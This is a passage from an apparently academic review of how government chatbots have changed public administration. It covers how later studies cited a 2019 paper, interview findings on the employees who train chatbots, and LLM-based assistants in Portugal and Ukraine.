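The database records expected or reported benefits, and 570 of the AI cases are marked as bringing "new services or channels". This label is not equivalent to the transformative class, because a chatbot is a new channel even if it gives the same answers as the telephone line. The label therefore combines two things that the 2019 paper tried to keep apart.

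More recent work focuses on generative AI, which composes new text, whereas UNA and its contemporaries returned stored answers. *Analysis of the generative AI landscape in the European public sector* (2025), by Brizuela, Combetto and Kotoglou, describes public bodies as adopting it quickly but struggling to put it into practice. Most uses were still pilots or explorations, according to *Published a report on the use of Generative AI*, a summary by the Italian region of Apulia. A later report from the Joint Research Centre finds that administrations are trying such tools for drafting documents, managing knowledge, processing information and delivering services. For the first three tasks, the chatbot's user is likely to be a civil servant.

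## How researchers used the paper, and what later chatbots show

Several teams in Europe and the United States have since interviewed the people who work with government chatbots, as van Noordt and Misuraca suggested. The teams report more change inside the offices than the 2019 paper did, though still first-order change. However, researchers who cite the paper mostly treat it as a description of early chatbots and pay little attention to its argument about change.

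### Citations of the 2019 paper

Cortés-Cediel, Segura-Tinoco and colleagues (2023) give the paper its fullest acknowledgement in their literature review, *Trends and challenges of e-government chatbots*. They searched three digital libraries, found 1,366 records including duplicates, and kept 52 papers. They name van Noordt and Misuraca's paper as one of the two most significant for their purposes among earlier studies of chatbots that public bodies had put into service. They summarise it as an exploratory study of three chatbots that answered common questions to save staff time on calls and emails, but they leave out its verdict on organisational change.

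Cortés-Cediel and colleagues cite eight works to support their statement that government chatbots have mainly given simple advice and information. These include van Noordt and Misuraca's 2022 article on AI across the European Union, but not the 2019 paper. They cite the 2022 article again when they say that comprehensive studies of what chatbots achieve are lacking.

Similarly, Maragno, Tangi and colleagues (2022), in *AI as an organizational agent to nurture*, cite the 2019 paper for the remark that chatbots are among the most researched uses of AI. They cite a different article from the same year for the point that chatbots had made information easier to find without radically changing services, although this is very close to the 2019 paper's own conclusion. They cite Misuraca's 2020 publications on other matters, such as how common chatbots are and whether employees fear for their jobs.

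Chen, Gascó-Hernandez and Esteve (2023), in *The Adoption and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Public Organizations*, cite the 2019 paper at least nine times, mostly on what chatbots can do, such as answering narrow questions, relieving staff of dull tasks and collecting feedback from citizens. Van Noordt and Misuraca had listed several of these benefits as other people's claims before turning to their own cases. Chen and colleagues do warn that people expect such benefits in an ideal scenario and that there is little evidence of them in practice.

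They also get some details wrong. They call the paper a comparative case study in Germany, although one of its three chatbots was Latvian and another Austrian. They write, without giving a source, that GovBot, also called Botty Bonn, lets citizens pay bills and taxes. Van Noordt and Misuraca had found no transaction it could handle except booking an appointment, and the same page that makes the claim about payments also says that all the chatbots in the 2019 study gave straightforward answers to common questions.

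These three groups neither dispute nor test the paper's conclusion when reviewing earlier research, so their citations are weak evidence that it is right. The interviews some of the groups did are much more useful.

### The employees who train the chatbot

Maragno and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano studied how introducing a chatbot affects jobs in a customer service department. They picked 14 European chatbots from a database of 215 AI projects and studied the six whose managers were available. Between September 2020 and October 2021 they held 24 interviews with 18 people. Three of the chatbots were fully operating and three were pilots. The chatbots answered common questions about subjects such as property, taxes and company registration, and one also helped people assess their Covid-19 symptoms.

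In all six organisations, employees had taken on the job of training the chatbot. They wrote its answers, read conversations that had gone wrong and added the words that citizens used instead of official terms. Managers looked for people who knew the office's rules well and had experience dealing with the public. These employees didn't need a technical background.

The table shows how much work this was. The last column multiplies the number of trainers by the share of their time.

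| Organisation | Employees | Trainers | Share of each trainer's time | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: central authority, northern Europe | over 2,000 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| B: local authority, central Europe | over 30,000 | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| C: public hospital, southern Europe | about 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| D: central authority, north-eastern Europe | about 160 | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| E: local authority, central Europe | about 75,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
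| F: local authority, southern Europe | about 200 | 3 | 15% | 0.45 |

Organisation D is the most relevant to the 2019 paper. Maragno and colleagues don't name it, but they describe a central agency in a country of about two million people that launched a chatbot in 2018 to answer questions about registering enterprises. That closely matches Latvia's Register of Enterprises and its chatbot, UNA. The chatbot's trainers spent four-fifths of their time on it and the rest serving clients. One said the organisation paid trainers more for their extra skills, and that the first trainer had moved to IT projects in another department. The nature of the work had clearly changed for these few people, contrary to what van Noordt and Misuraca had inferred from documents.

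If D is the Register, the figures also help explain why it later switched UNA off, since training UNA may well have taken more staff time than answering the remaining calls. At roughly 160 working hours a month each, 3.2 full-time posts come to about 500 hours, while the Register's staff averaged 200 hours a month on phone calls in 2022. The comparison is rough because the interviews took place a year or more earlier and the figure for calls may leave out work done between them.

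The work of training a chatbot doesn't seem to grow in proportion to its number of users. Two people looked after B's chatbot, which handled 15,000 questions a day. Someone has to write and update each answer whether ten people read it or ten thousand, so a small agency pays a lot for each answer it gives. This gives offices a practical reason to share a chatbot, besides convenience for citizens.

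Maragno and colleagues call the combination of chatbot, trainers and manager an "AI team" and consider it a new form of organising. They don't use the 2019 paper's categories, but by those categories the teams are a first-order change, because a few people got new duties inside a department that still answered questions. Maragno and colleagues also interviewed mostly project managers and trainers, who had reason to think the chatbot important. They did not compare what citizens had to do before and after the launch, so they could not have detected any second-order change in the procedures.

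Some managers wanted to connect their chatbot to others. Organisation A planned to pass tax questions automatically to the tax authority's chatbot, and to receive questions from it in the same way. Organisation B's manager wondered how to join single bots into a "mother-bot or federation of bots". Estonia had the same aim for the whole state with Bürokratt, a programme to link different agencies' assistants. These plans all address the problem of ten separate chatbots, which van Noordt and Misuraca had predicted. The linked chatbots would send a question to the right office, but the citizen might still have to apply to each office separately.

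### State agencies in the United States

Chen and colleagues used Google searches to find 47 American state agencies with chatbots, and 22 agreed to take part. Between May and July 2022 they interviewed 39 people, nearly half of them top managers. Nine of the agencies handled unemployment insurance.

Many agencies had acquired their chatbots in an emergency. One unemployment office received 12,000 to 15,000 calls a week before the pandemic and more than 200,000 at the peak. Federal relief money paid for some of the chatbots, and some vendors offered free trials. Agencies also copied one another. Officials from state workforce agencies met weekly during the pandemic, and chatbots came up repeatedly as a way to cope. Van Noordt and Misuraca had worried about what would happen if offices copied the early examples, and these agencies did so under great pressure. Of the 22 agencies, 20 had set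 up their own chatbot and two used one that the state provided centrally.

The chatbots mostly gave information and didn't ask users to identify themselves. Some users found this frustrating, because they wanted to know about their own claim and got a general answer. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to offer more personal help once users can log in. Latvia's Register made a similar forecast for UNA in 2018, but it didn't come true.

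The interviews give some direct support to the idea that offices stop at providing information because it is easy. Privacy rules caused these agencies few problems because everything in the chatbots was already public. Most could manage the extra work with existing staff, and a vendor or the state's IT department supplied the technical skills. Chen and colleagues themselves connect the manageable difficulties to the simple task. An agency that wanted its chatbot to accept a claim would have to verify the claimant's identity and protect the data, which most of these agencies had not yet had to do.

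Chen and colleagues asked why agencies adopted chatbots and what helped or hindered them, so they did not measure the order of change. Two of them, Chen and Gasco-Hernandez, studied the results of chatbot use in *Uncovering the Results of AI Chatbot Use in the Public Sector* (2025). This study also draws on interviews at 22 state agencies, very probably the same ones, so the two articles shouldn't count as independent evidence.

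The effect on workload was unclear, according to *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations* (Parker, 2026), a University at Albany news release about the study. Some agencies had fewer calls and emails, while at others the demand moved from one channel to another. This matters because relief for staff was the main benefit UNA's supporters had advertised, and van Noordt and Misuraca had largely accepted it as real.

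The agencies more consistently reported learning about the public from records of conversations, which showed what questions people asked, which words they used and what they couldn't find. Several agencies rewrote parts of their websites as a result. Van Noordt and Misuraca mentioned surveys and feedback as possible uses of chatbots, but their three case descriptions don't cover what the offices learned from citizens' questions.

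The changes Parker describes are still first-order, because they affect the explanations and not the requirements. They could lead to something larger if, for example, an agency noticed that thousands of people were confused by the same document and stopped asking for it. According to the release, many of the chatbots were recent and there was little evidence on long-term effects.

### Local governments in Italy

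Banfi and Pedroni (2026), in *Verso un'amministrazione pubblica conversazionale*, interviewed 26 managers and officials in Lombardy, Emilia-Romagna and Lazio in 2024 and 2025. They chose these regions because an index had rated them the most digitally advanced in Italy. Even there, they found that AI use was uneven and still experimental. Offices were poorly connected with one another, had trouble managing their data and lacked staff with the right skills. Many interviewees thought chatbots could help, but the benefit depended heavily on the quality of the information they drew on.

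The study is about obstacles and communication and did not measure first-order or second-order change, but its account of Italian digitalisation fits the 2019 argument. Banfi and Pedroni write that Italian administrations have often moved paper procedures online without redesigning them, and so duplicated tasks. A chatbot in such an office will have a more complicated procedure to explain.

Ducci, Fenili and Gianotti (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale, comunicazione pubblica e fiducia nelle istituzioni*, mapped the chatbots on Italian municipal websites between March 2024 and April 2025 and interviewed suppliers and staff. They also found few chatbots, and large differences in how municipalities managed them. They did not measure the order of change either.

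### Assistants that use large language models

A large language model is trained on huge amounts of text and generates a new answer each time instead of returning a stored one. This removes much of the work of collecting example sentences and lets an assistant cover many more subjects and languages. A conclusion based on three much simpler programs might therefore not hold for these models.

Portugal's assistant is a good test because it covers so many services. At the end of 2024, the government replaced the earlier assistants on its portal with one that can talk about more than 2,300 public services in 12 languages (gov.pt, 2024). People can type or speak to it, and an animated figure can reply. It uses OpenAI's ChatGPT model with a specially prepared collection of information about the services, according to *Nova assistente virtual do gov.pt facilita a interação dos cidadãos*, a statement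 by AMA, the agency then responsible for modernising the administration.

Two years earlier, Maragno and colleagues had called a national chatbot for every question about public affairs "certainly too futuristic". The Portuguese assistant comes fairly close to being one. Citizens can ask it about any of these services without first working out which office is responsible, so Portugal has avoided the ten separate chatbots, at least for information.

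But both announcements present the assistant as a way to get information about services, not to carry them out. OECD's *Virtual Assistant for Public Services* similarly describes an earlier version, which ran on ChatGPT 3.5, as being for people who need to know how to access and use a service. On the 2019 paper's scale, the assistant Portugal launched in 2024 belongs with UNA and WienBot under information provision, even though it is technically far more advanced.

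Its breadth is only partly due to the language model. Someone had to gather information on all those services from many public bodies and keep it current, which was also the hard part for Latvia's shared chatbot Zintis. Portugal is working on the services themselves through a separate project on the same portal, a virtual Citizen Shop based on the principle that the state should not ask people for information it already has.

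In September 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation opened Diia.AI, an assistant on the state services portal Diia, to the public. Its first service was an income certificate, which a user requests in the chat after logging in and receives in her account. This lets her complete a more substantial official transaction in the conversation than booking an appointment through GovBot.

The language model's part is to recognise that the user wants an income certificate, however she phrases the request. The login establishes who she is, and state records supply the figures. The certificate is an easy service to start with because it only restates income information the state already holds, so no official has to weigh her case. A disability benefit or a building permit requires someone to decide whether the applicant should get it, and making a chatbot better at conversation doesn't settle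 who may make that decision.

Whether Diia.AI brought second-order change depends on what people had to do before. The state now delivers the certificate in a new way to someone who would otherwise have gone to a tax office, but the chat replaces a few clicks for someone who could already order it through an online form.

Other European cases, including the Irish tax authority's voice assistant, Trelleborg's benefit decisions and Latvia's new company registration, also show that a transaction doesn't require a large language model. In each case, the office gave a program access to the necessary records and changed the procedure so the program could do part of the work. Portugal had a much more capable program in 2024 but used it to explain services.

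This supports van Noordt and Misuraca's view that the procedures, not the technology, were the main obstacle. But large language models have weakened their expectation that each office's chatbot would know only its own affairs, because a single assistant can now explain a whole government's services if the offices supply the information.

In *Public Encounters and Government Chatbots*, Alishani, Homburg and Velsberg write that public bodies around the world now offer chatbots both to answer questions and to deliver digital services. Vincent Homburg, who co-wrote the 2007 study of the myths of e-government, is a long-standing critic of e-government's promises. Ott Velsberg, the Estonian government's chief data officer, is responsible for carrying some of them out. They and Alishani ask what administrators should expect when citizens deal with the state through a chatbot. For Diia.AI, that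 would mean recording how many people who request a certificate get it without contacting an office, and what the officials who used to issue it do now.
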